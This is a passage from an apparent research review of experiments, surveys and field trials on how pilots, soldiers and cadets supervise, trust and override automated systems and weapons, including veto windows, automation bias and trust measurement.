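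Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions permitting a change of course, height or speed. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the goals within the clearance were incompatible, or the aircraft's automated systems carried out a sound clearance inappropriately. The pilots could refuse the proposed action or intervene.

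The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did particularly badly when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss it if the automation did more than they expected. For example, if a pilot approves a descent and the computer also changes the aircraft's speed, the pilot can confirm that the descent has begun and has no particular reason to check the speed. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation, combined with the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

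Olson's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), reports closely matching results. It also found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected conflicts less well, as the theory of misuse would predict, but so did pilots with low trust in the automation. This is possibly because people who distrust a system use it less and so learn less about how it behaves, though the dissertation's abstract does not settle this. If the pattern holds for weapons, a commander could not make a crew vigilant just by making it suspicious of the machine. The crew would also need to know how the machine normally behaves.

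The two works probably describe the same pilots, so they are better treated as one piece of evidence. That evidence is strong in one respect, because the participants were qualified on the aircraft and doing something close to their ordinary job. The conflicts were far more frequent than in service. Pilots who meet a problem in every descent have good reason to become suspicious, yet these pilots still missed many. They would probably miss more in ordinary flying, where nearly every clearance is sound.

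Time pressure therefore weakens consent as well as veto. A machine at level 5 acts only after its operator approves, but an aircraft or missile keeps approaching while the operator decides. If a shot is useful only when approved within ten seconds, the crew will be tempted to approve it before they understand the situation.

### Approval and veto compared

In 2002, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared management by consent with management by exception. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones that had to find targets, working under each of these modes and under manual control. The decision aid was always correct for some participants and 95% correct for the others, and the experimenters did not tell participants which they had.

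Management by consent had some clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Its effects on trust, workload and people's ratings of their own awareness varied with the number of drones and the reliability of the aid. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell reported that a 2004 follow-up found no such difference between management by consent and management by exception. They also objected that both experiments applied a single level of automation to several jobs at once, such as navigating the drones and managing their sensors and weapons. An advantage for consent could have come from any of these jobs.

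In their own experiment, Cummings and Mitchell automated the flying completely, kept the help with navigation constant, and varied only the help with schedules and weapons. The twelve participants included students, officer trainees and active-duty military personnel. Each supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defenses, in a simulation that ran about four times faster than real time. They did one half-hour session with seven unexpected events and another with 13.

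Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. The lowest level gave them a table of times, and the second showed the times on a colored timeline. The third added warnings about busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action, using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds before each one.

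Sometimes a commander removed a target from the list and announced the change in a chat window. Participants using the highest level of automation then had to remember the message and veto the attack when the box came up. At the lower levels, participants had to remember not to fire.

Participants destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busier sessions. By the experimenters' nominal count of opportunities, the error rate was about 19% in the busier sessions and 4% in the others. Cummings and Mitchell noted that people with automatic firing made more of these errors than people at the two middle levels, and interpreted this as a sign of automation bias.

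The evidence for that interpretation is weak. The difference between the levels was not statistically significant, and with three people at each level, one distracted person could account for it. The people at the lowest level also made more errors than those in the middle, and they cannot have been deferring to automatic firing because they fired every weapon themselves. Overload is a more likely cause of their errors, and may have contributed to the errors of those whose computer fired for them. However, Cummings had reported automation bias in 2004 in research on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, so the interpretation did not rest on this experiment alone.

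The people with automatic firing scored best on questions about what was currently happening, although this difference was also not statistically significant. They had fewer buttons to press and more time to watch. They still did not reliably make the right vetoes. They had 30 seconds to veto, longer than the few seconds a missile crew may get, but the reason to veto was in a chat message that had arrived earlier. Repeating the cancellation during the countdown might have helped more than making the countdown longer.

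Cummings and Mitchell also found the opposite of Ruff's 2002 result in their closest equivalent to consent. In the busier sessions, people who received suggestions did worse than everyone else. But the comparison with level 5 is loose, because the machine did not propose each shot and wait for approval. The trouble seems to have come from a button that let operators ask to postpone an attack. The display drew their attention to busy periods that might never arrive, and they spent their time rearranging the schedule. The result is probably better evidence about how to display a forecast than about whether people should approve a weapon's actions.

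Some overloaded operators attended to only part of the fleet. One who looked after two drones at a time missed three targets, while another who tried to manage all four missed six and left a drone circling for almost five minutes. Neglecting some of the drones was therefore a sensible way to cope. A neglected drone attacks no one if firing is manual, but if firing is automatic it carries on through its list, so an operator who copes this way gives up the veto over every unwatched drone.

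### The time it takes to check

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes several experiments on drone supervision at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, people planned routes for one or three simulated drones with varying amounts of automated help. They took longer when the automation was high, because the aid was imperfect and they spent time checking what it had done.

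These people were supervising the software as a designer would want. Had it given them a short veto window, they would have had to stop checking or let some routes through unchecked. The system's measured speed would have improved because nobody was holding it up, and a commander who judged it by speed could easily mistake this for success.

Two further experiments combined different levels of automation within a job. Participants first assigned new tasks to the drones and then changed the drones' routes to match. They finished faster when both steps had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. Participants in the first experiment reported a fairly low workload, so the laboratory repeated it with more frequent and harder tasks. They again performed better when the levels were similar. Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode confusion.

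A battery that waits for approval before firing at aircraft, but fires at missiles unless someone stops it, would similarly mix levels of automation. An operator who forgot which rule applied to the current track might wait for an approval request that would not come. The drone experiments do not show how often this would happen, since their tasks involved routes and images rather than weapons, but they give a reason to test a mixed arrangement before relying on the crew's veto.

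Even an operator with plenty of time must decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this decision with working air traffic controllers, airline pilots and flight dispatchers. They taught the participants the rules of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. The groups then worked together through simulated incidents such as communication failures, thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

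The controllers had to decide when to intervene. Early on, they had little evidence that anything was wrong, and taking back control would add to their workload and slow the traffic. If they waited for better evidence, they would have to take over when the situation was already getting worse. An automatic alert did not solve this problem, because whoever set its threshold had to choose between warning too early and too late.

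Dekker and Woods also distinguish between two things a supervisor may need to notice: a disturbance in the process, such as two aircraft on converging paths, and a sign that whoever is in charge is not dealing with it. An alert can detect the converging paths fairly easily, but the controller needs to know whether the pilots are dealing with the problem.

The study was qualitative, and the controllers were supervising human pilots as well as automation, so it provides no error rate that could be applied to weapons. It does show that the problem arises among experienced professionals. Dekker and Woods found a parallel in a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell how their intervention would interact with automatic corrections already under way and frequently left faults to escalate.

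### Action with no veto

In one condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance*, the psychologist Peter Hancock gave pilots no say in the decision to fire. He recruited 12 pilots with between just under 100 and 5,500 hours of flying experience. In a single-seat simulator, they steered along a displayed path and corrected any of five lights and four gauges that went out of range. Meanwhile, targets shaped like cubes, spheres or pyramids appeared on the ground about once a minute, and each shape required a particular weapon.

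Each pilot flew for six minutes with partial automation, six minutes with full automation, and three shorter periods with none. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon, with no input from the pilot. Full automation was level 7 or above on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Hancock expected full automation to help the pilots do their other work better but also to feel more demanding, because they would still be responsible for a weapon they did not control. He based this on earlier research linking stress to jobs that combine responsibility with little authority. But the pilots' ratings showed no significant difference in workload between any of the conditions, and their mood did not change significantly between the start and end of the session.

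The mood result is weak evidence about the effect of losing a veto. The pilots filled in the mood questionnaire only before the first flight and after the last, so it mixes the effect of six minutes of full automation with that of everything else they did. They rated workload after every flight, so those ratings are better evidence. Hancock suggested that the ratings might have missed a difference because the automated flights lasted six minutes and the manual ones four. That could have hidden a difference between automated and manual flying, but not between full and partial automation, since both lasted six minutes. Better explanations are that the flights were short, there were few pilots, and the targets were simulated pyramids, so using the wrong weapon hurt nobody.

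Performance differed between the two kinds of automation. The pilots responded faster to a light or gauge when they released the weapon themselves (3.28 seconds on average) than when the computer did (3.81 seconds), but they kept closer to the flight path when the computer released it. Both differences only just reached statistical significance.

Hancock recommends that pilots keep control of weapon release and says this follows from their measured performance. The monitoring result supports the recommendation, but a designer who cared most about accurate flying could use the tracking result to argue for automating it. Hancock writes that it is hard to say how many milliseconds of response time are worth a given improvement in tracking. Responsibility for the strike is a stronger reason than these figures to leave the decision with the pilot.

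The pilots evidently kept track of what the weapon did even when they had no power to stop it. For the last target in each automated flight, the computer chose the wrong weapon. Afterwards, the pilots had to say how many targets the fully automated system had destroyed correctly, and only one pilot got it wrong. But Hancock had told them to expect the question so that they would not ignore the weapon. In service, a pilot who could do nothing about a wrong shot would have less reason to look for one, apart from needing to report it.

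The experiment did not measure trust or felt responsibility, and a measure of workload would not show how responsible people felt. The balloon-gambling experiments on risk-taking found that people's sense of agency fell as automation rose, but a person can have little sense of agency and still feel responsible. An officer may feel that the machine caused a launch and still expect to answer for it at the inquiry, or feel guilty about a death they could not have prevented.

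Hancock remarked that researchers had rarely tested conditions like his, despite the already large literature on people and automation. One reason may be that someone who cannot intervene produces very little behavior to record. In the fully automated flights, Hancock had no targeting performance to analyze, only the pilots' answers to a question about what the computer had done.

### How far veto experiments can stand in

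Experiments without a veto are scarce, but for some purposes studies of management by exception are a reasonable substitute. If an operator never uses the veto, the machine does what it would have done without one, and the screen shows the same events. Evidence about how well people keep up with those events should therefore carry over fairly well. So should the finding that cancelled targets slip through mainly when people are busy, because removing the veto would not make a heavy workload easier to handle.

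Findings about motivation are harder to apply to automation that troops cannot override. A veto gives people a reason to monitor the machine. Without one, they may sensibly turn to other work, or they may watch more anxiously because no one can correct a mistake. Experiments in which everyone has a veto cannot show which is more likely, since all the participants have the same reason to look. They also provide little evidence about stress. An operator who had 30 seconds to stop a wrong shot and missed the chance may feel guilt, while one who saw the error but had no way to stop it may feel helpless or angry, and may object to using the system again. Studies without a veto would also need another measure of trust, because researchers could not count vetoes.

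Ruff's two studies don't provide a dependable trend for predicting how people would perform with no veto, because their results differed on whether people did worse under exception than under consent. Moving from consent to exception changes what happens when a person does nothing. Removing the veto is also a different kind of change, because then acting makes no difference either.

Researchers could test that last step by pairing participants. One would supervise a simulated weapon with a working veto, and the other, who would have no control, would watch a replay of the same session, including any shots the first person had stopped. Because both would see the same events, any difference in their stress, attention or sense of responsibility would have to come from having control or from knowing they had it. Researchers could ask about responsibility immediately after a wrong strike.

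### Failures that come too often

Every one of these experiments that tested people against errors made the errors far more common than a working weapon could tolerate.

| Experiment | Participants | Control they had | Errors or conflicts they faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 students; 423 online adults | Could reject advice | Random advice |
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 volunteers | Could reject advice | Aid wrong 20% or 40% of the time |
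| Olson and Sarter | 30 Boeing 757 pilots | Could refuse or intervene | One conflict in every descent |
| Ruff and colleagues, 2002 | 12 volunteers | Manual control, approval or veto | Aid wrong 5% of the time or never |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12 students and military personnel | Manual firing, or veto at the highest level | Two or three cancelled targets per half hour |
| *Task partitioning effects* | 12 pilots | None over weapon release under full automation | Wrong weapon for one target in six |

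Experimenters have little choice but to make the automation err often. If a computer picked the wrong weapon once in 1,000 targets, and targets appeared once a minute as they did in Hancock's simulator, a pilot would have to fly for nearly 17 hours, on average, to see one error. Twelve pilots would need about 200 hours between them to produce a dozen errors, and a dozen is too few to compare two designs with any confidence.

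Frequent errors probably distort laboratory results in two ways. People who have just seen a machine fail tend to check it more, so the results may understate how often a crew would miss the first failure in months. They may also overstate how readily people reject a machine, because crews have less reason to abandon equipment that nearly always works. Neither distortion applies to Holbrook's volunteers, who never learned when the robot was wrong. Hancock also expected real targets to be much rarer than those in his experiment. Operators would then face a long watch, which people are bad at, rather than a busy six minutes.

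The lack of danger is harder to correct for, because the direction of its effect is unknown. Fear might sharpen an operator's attention or narrow it to a single track. Holbrook and colleagues speculate that stress could make people more inclined to treat a machine as a teammate and defer to it, but their task could not test this. Cummings and Mitchell offered $50 to the best performer, which gave people a reason to score well but did not reproduce the choice between losing an airfield and killing a friendly pilot.

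## Survey experiments with cadets and officers

Most laboratory volunteers were students or other civilians, and soldiers may defer to machines less readily. Survey experiments can reach military personnel more cheaply than simulator studies can. They are questionnaires in which researchers randomly vary what each respondent sees, such as whether a piece of advice is right or wrong. The respondents in these studies had full control. They either received advice they could reject, which is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, or gave opinions about hypothetical machines.

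### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 45% completed the survey in May 2025. The public sample comes from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries and includes only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

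Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practiced on five aircraft with no time limit and found out immediately whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more. The picture showed enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds but completely hid one of the three features in the five harder ones.

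After most first answers, a "team member" offered an identification. The survey described this adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Respondents saw their first answer again and could keep it or switch. In about one round in nine, respondents got no advice and their first answer stood.

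| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice from an AI or a human, all rounds | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

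The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are calculated over all easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also analyzed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background in and attitudes toward AI. In those rounds, the rate was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets still made the error less than half as often as the public, but wrong advice misled them in about one round in 12.

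The two groups' almost identical rates of rejecting correct advice are not a reliable comparison, because they probably include people who already agreed with the advice. Kahn and colleagues counted a rejection whenever someone did not switch after correct advice. About 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and cadets kept their first answer in 229 of them. Many of those first answers must have been right and so already matched the advice.

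A rough calculation can separate agreement from rejection if we assume that half of the advice was right, that first answers were as accurate as in practice, and that nobody abandoned an answer the AI had confirmed.

| Estimated outcome when the AI disagreed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct advice | 30 of 59 rounds (about 50%) | 304 of 382 rounds (about 80%) |
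| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 20 of 199 rounds (about 10%) | 143 of 414 rounds (about 35%) |

On these assumptions, the cadets were better at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. The estimates could be well off, because time pressure and partly hidden aircraft may have made first answers less accurate than during practice. But they show that the groups could differ greatly despite similar rejection rates. Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The estimates agree, but they reduce the cadets' rejections of correct advice from 229 rounds to about 30, compared with 20 rounds in which they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

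### Why the cadets did better

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were better at recognizing aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. As in the drone experiment, deferring makes sense if the adviser is likely to be more accurate, so some of the public's switching may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

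Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five questions are a crude measure of skill. Someone who guessed on all five would get at least four right about 19% of the time. Even so, skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the cadets and the public. In the full nine-country survey, people who got every practice question wrong switched their answers after slightly more than 25% of AI advice, compared with 18% for people with perfect scores. That difference is proportionally smaller than the one between the cadets and the public.

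The three years between the surveys are another possible explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying these aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point strongly supports comparing the accuracy of people's first answers across the years. It gives less support for comparing their responses to AI advice, because by 2025 many people had seen chatbots give wrong answers in a confident tone. Kahn and colleagues accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher scores for AI background. A new public sample from 2025 would have made the comparison much stronger.

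Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot prove West Point's training caused the difference. Every cadet had received some of it, and the academy selects its students, so there was no group of similar cadets without the training to compare them with. Neither AI background nor attitudes toward AI predicted who would follow wrong advice once the analysis accounted for the other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets from that mistake, although the analysis looked for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one.

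The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The researchers wrote that description themselves, though Defense One (2026) incorrectly reported that the cadets were looking at the tool's own confidence indicators. The cadets' response is a sign of good judgment, since a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. It could not help them in this task, because the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong just as often as the other one.

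The results apply most directly to crews who receive advice and have time to reject it. In the survey, no weapon would launch if a cadet did nothing. The survey also could not test the other form of automation bias, which is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. People who received no advice could not revise their answers.

### The curve linking AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used the 2022 survey to test a broader theory about who relies on AI. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to avoid it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to judge it more accurately. They based this on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South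 Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Chinese and Russian samples covered only urban adults.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a background score from 0 to 1. They estimated how often people at each score would switch their answers after AI advice. The estimate rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest. When they used familiarity alone, the estimate rose more sharply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

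This curve measures reliance more directly than it measures bias. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch after AI advice, including switches that corrected a mistake, so someone who switches often may be taking good advice. A separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice gives more direct evidence. In this group, the share of switches that corrected an error instead of introducing one rose with AI background, from about 50% to nearly 70%. This suggests that those with more AI background were better at telling when to switch.

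The right-hand end of the curve is less certain than the middle. About three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, and none scored above 0.9. The published coefficients imply that the 16% estimate is for a perfect score of 1, so it is an extrapolation beyond the survey data.

Kahn and colleagues argue that West Point cadets, whose background scores averaged 0.41, were further along the curve toward good calibration than the public, who averaged 0.25. That depends on where the curve peaks. In the raw averages, switching was most common near a score of 0.22, which would put the cadets past the peak. But the fitted curve adds 1.289x − 1.547x² to the log-odds of switching, where x is the background score, so it peaks at 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. That would put the average cadet almost exactly where people rely on AI most. The two studies also calculated the score slightly differently,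 so the curve only weakly supports the claim that AI knowledge explains the cadets' results.

### What officers say they want

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 what kind of system they would want to work with. Many had decades of service, and the military will draw its future generals and admirals from this group. In *Trust but verify*, an earlier article on the same survey, Lushenko (2024) reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and cautions that it does not represent the whole US military.

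Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces were using in a large war against a peer adversary. The survey randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians it killed and who regulated it. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features vary independently, so researchers can estimate each one's average effect on people's answers. The officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

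| Feature of the technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Person and machine share control | 0.68 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

The officers trusted fully autonomous technology less than technology with shared control, but they also rated manually operated technology lower. They apparently wanted some human control and help from the machine. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Full autonomy reduced trust further when the purpose was a strike.

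The officers' average trust ratings were mostly favorable, although Lushenko emphasizes their skepticism. Even fully autonomous technology scored above the scale's midpoint of 0.5, and the only rating in the table below it was for the highest number of civilian deaths. Moving from the fewest civilian deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, over three times the effect of moving from shared control to full autonomy.

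Precision could also compensate for a loss of control. Raising precision from moderate to maximum increased trust by 0.11, while full autonomy reduced it by 0.09. If these average effects can be added together, officers would trust a very precise system that they could not control about as much as a moderately precise one that they could. That may not hold for strikes, where autonomy troubled them more.

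International regulation also raised officers' trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, but not significantly more than US regulation did. Trust depended little on whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space, or on which other countries had adopted it. Regulation differs from an override because a regulator can restrict how a force uses a weapon but cannot stop a particular shot.

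Lushenko presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. *Trust but verify* discusses the same answers as views about AI on the battlefield. That interpretation seems to fit the scenario better, because the officers read about a technology that Army forces were using during a war. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that affect decisions in a crisis.

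### Younger officers in training

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at US colleges. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This is compatible with the West Point results, because cadets could be warier than civilians their age but less wary than senior officers.

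Lushenko examined cadets' views further with the philosopher Robert Sparrow in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues summarize this work as showing that people in the military may trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use and oversight, whereas research often assumes that young military personnel will trust AI.

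Sparrow has also proposed, with the philosopher Adam Henschke, that future forces may include "minotaur" teams, in which AI makes the decisions and people carry them out. A soldier in such a team might be able to override the machine only by disobeying an order. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, Lushenko discusses with Sparrow and Henschke what this would mean for trust, and says that their research found cadets "can be trained to trust and support" minotaur warfare. Showing that would require measuring cadets' attitudes before and after training, or comparing trained cadets with untrained ones. A survey of attitudes at one time can only suggest that training could have this effect.

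For *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) surveyed more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen, nearly all aged 18 to 24, at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They described four levels of autonomy and asked whether respondents would deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots.

| What the robot could do | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy |
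|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator controlling it | 3.3% |
| Some preprogrammed functions by itself | 6.0% |
| Use force in predefined areas through preprogrammed decisions | About 32% |
| Act as a fully autonomous weapon | About 47% |

The last two figures are calculated from other results in the article. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with the most autonomous system, but the unwilling share was 41.9% in the navy, 48.2% in the army and 50% in the air force. Many of the others were unsure, and 13.2% of all respondents were fully willing to deploy with it. The survey is better evidence of widespread discomfort than of majority refusal.

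The cadets' reasons were mostly practical. More than 86% rated the accuracy of targeting and identification as an important risk, and 83% rated safety as one. Loss of human control was important to 75.5%, and accountability problems to 59.4%. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that the cadets worried more about a machine going out of control than about who would answer for it. The cadets may also have assumed that, as officers, they would be accountable in any case.

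### When troops have no choice

An officer's approval of a system is poor evidence of trust in it. Lushenko (2023) warns in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may endorse technology they do not trust. In the podcast, Lushenko attributes this to senior leaders' belief that AI will transform war and that the United States needs it to stay ahead. A commander could therefore approve an automated weapon, and a crew could operate it for months, despite serious doubts on both their parts.

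Stated attitudes toward AI may also fail to predict whether people who are free to choose will accept its advice in a particular case, such as identifying an aircraft. Among West Point cadets and civilians, those with favorable views of AI were not significantly more likely to follow its wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn did report that the people who trusted AI least were the least likely to switch their answers, so attitudes may still have some influence.

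Refusing in a survey also has no consequences. In the Australian survey, 27 respondents were reluctant to deploy with a robot that a human controlled completely, and another 24 were unsure. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the descriptions of less autonomous robots could apply to equipment the Australian forces already use, such as remotely operated gun turrets. They doubt that these cadets would refuse to serve alongside it. An actual refusal could mean disobeying an order, so most would probably deploy.

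If soldiers could not override a machine, the willing and the unwilling might be hard to tell apart once deployed. Surveys are therefore more useful here than where people can show distrust by switching a machine off. But the answers would predict behavior only where orders left some room for choice. Senior officers often have that room when they decide how to develop a system and train people to use it. Junior officers may have it in the field. Galliott and Wyatt expect that a platoon that distrusts a robot would probably ignore it, use it as little as possible or leave it behind, regardless of doctrine.

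## Military exercises and field trials

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, took armed robotic vehicles through live gunnery and often scored well, but did many tasks by hand despite substantial training on the automation. In all the exercises and trials described here, people could take over from the machine, reject its output or choose not to use it. These events therefore provide evidence about automation that troops can override, under conditions closer to service than those of a survey.

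### Gunnery with robotic vehicles

In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (2022), Brewer, Baker and colleagues studied 12 soldiers from one platoon at Fort Carson. Four crewed two modified armored vehicles, and eight worked as operators and gunners of the robotic vehicles. Evaluators scored each engagement out of 100 by how quickly the crew dealt with its targets, and a crew needed 70 to qualify.

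The four robotic-vehicle crews qualified in 23 of their 28 engagements. Two crews qualified every time and another failed once. The least experienced crew failed the other four times because it was slow to identify and destroy targets.

The same soldiers gave the equipment poor ratings:

| Statement or system rated | Scale | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the cameras and other awareness systems | 0 to 100 | 25.9 | 50.6 |
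| The vehicle is safe | 1 to 7 | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| The vehicle is trustworthy | 1 to 7 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| The vehicle is capable of autonomy | 1 to 7 | 1.43 | 2.00 |

The crews could score well despite their low trust in the automation because they could do the work themselves. Their scores are evidence of how well people shot with a robotic vehicle, but provide little evidence of how well its automation worked.

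Doing tasks by hand is also an imperfect sign of distrust. The soldiers said in their reviews that they doubted the equipment's safety and reliability, but the vehicles had a speed limit in autonomous mode, so an operator who trusted the automation completely might still have driven by hand to get there sooner. It is also unclear whether the distrust was a mistake. The vehicles were early prototypes with technical faults, and Brewer and colleagues do not report how often the automation failed, so the ratings cannot be compared with its actual reliability. The averages seem to come from only six or seven answers per role.

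The gunners rated the self-driving function poorly although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. If so, a crew's ratings are not independent, and one person's bad experience could lower several scores.

The team also looked for signs of good teamwork in what crews said to each other. In transcripts of four gunnery runs, words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", usually made up 6% to 8% of the talk, compared with about 2.7% in ordinary language. In the lowest-scoring run, they made up about 4%. Assessing teamwork this way would not interrupt a crew, but four runs are far too few to validate the method.

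*Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another* (U.S. Army, August 2020) gives a much more optimistic account of related work. It describes a simulation at West Point in which cadets operated a robotic gun vehicle, with one of the Fort Carson researchers as vehicle commander. The simulation was intended to find possible measures of trust, and the article contains no trust scores.

### Six events, 114 soldiers

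The Pentagon has found it hard to design questionnaires that really measure trust in weapons. In 2023 it set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng et al., 2025) describes the part of the program that deals with armed drones and four-legged robots that carry guns. The researchers collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events: a tabletop war game, a drone demonstration, a virtual environment, force-on-force exercises, an engineering event and live-fire trials.

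Existing trust questionnaires came mainly from research on civilians, so the team wrote its own. The team asked soldiers whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for jobs that could get people killed, such as providing covering fire or avoiding fratricide. At several events, soldiers answered before training, after training and after using the equipment, so their answers can show how experience changes trust.

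The questionnaire did not work as intended. The team used factor analysis, which finds which answers rise and fall together. Three groups of questions made sense: whether the device follows the plan and works, whether it is dangerous, and how it compares with a soldier. A fourth group contained favorable questions about trust whose answers ran in the opposite direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot is effective but dangerous cannot accurately answer whether it is "safe and effective".

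In the live-fire trial, three groups of soldiers used a drone that performed with varying success, so the trial could have tested whether trust follows reliability. It ended when all three drones had broken. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers could adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. The team was still analyzing its data in 2025 and had not published trust scores, so CaTE's main contribution up to then concerned how to measure trust.

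### Fighter pilots with uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot may soon supervise several uncrewed aircraft at once. If one malfunctions, the pilot might lose trust in all of them, including those that work. Laboratory research had found this effect with other kinds of automation. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues looked for it in 13 experienced fighter pilots.

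Each pilot flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four uncrewed aircraft. In four of the scenarios, one aircraft made an error. In Mator and Piper's plan for the experiment, set out in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report this before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one aircraft to attack a ground target, which gave the researchers a behavioral measure of trust alongside the pilots' ratings.

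One faulty aircraft did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others, so their trust was specific in Lee and See's terms. The faulty aircraft required more mental effort from the pilots than the reliable ones, which matters because pilots have other work to do.

The result is encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. The battle manager told anyone who missed the fault, so the pilots always knew which aircraft to doubt. A fault in software or data shared by all four aircraft would give pilots no single aircraft to doubt. The faulty aircraft also corrected itself, so nobody had to stop it. With 13 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that others needed to replicate the study.

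Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, came closer to testing an override by deliberately giving people wrong recommendations. Their employer, the training company CAE USA, paid for the experiment. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions in an F-16 simulator, directing four uncrewed aircraft against air defenses. Every mission contained five radar signals, some from real targets and some from decoys. A cockpit tablet combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could ignore the recommendation or open the separate readings to check it. After each decision, they saw a message showing whether they had been right.

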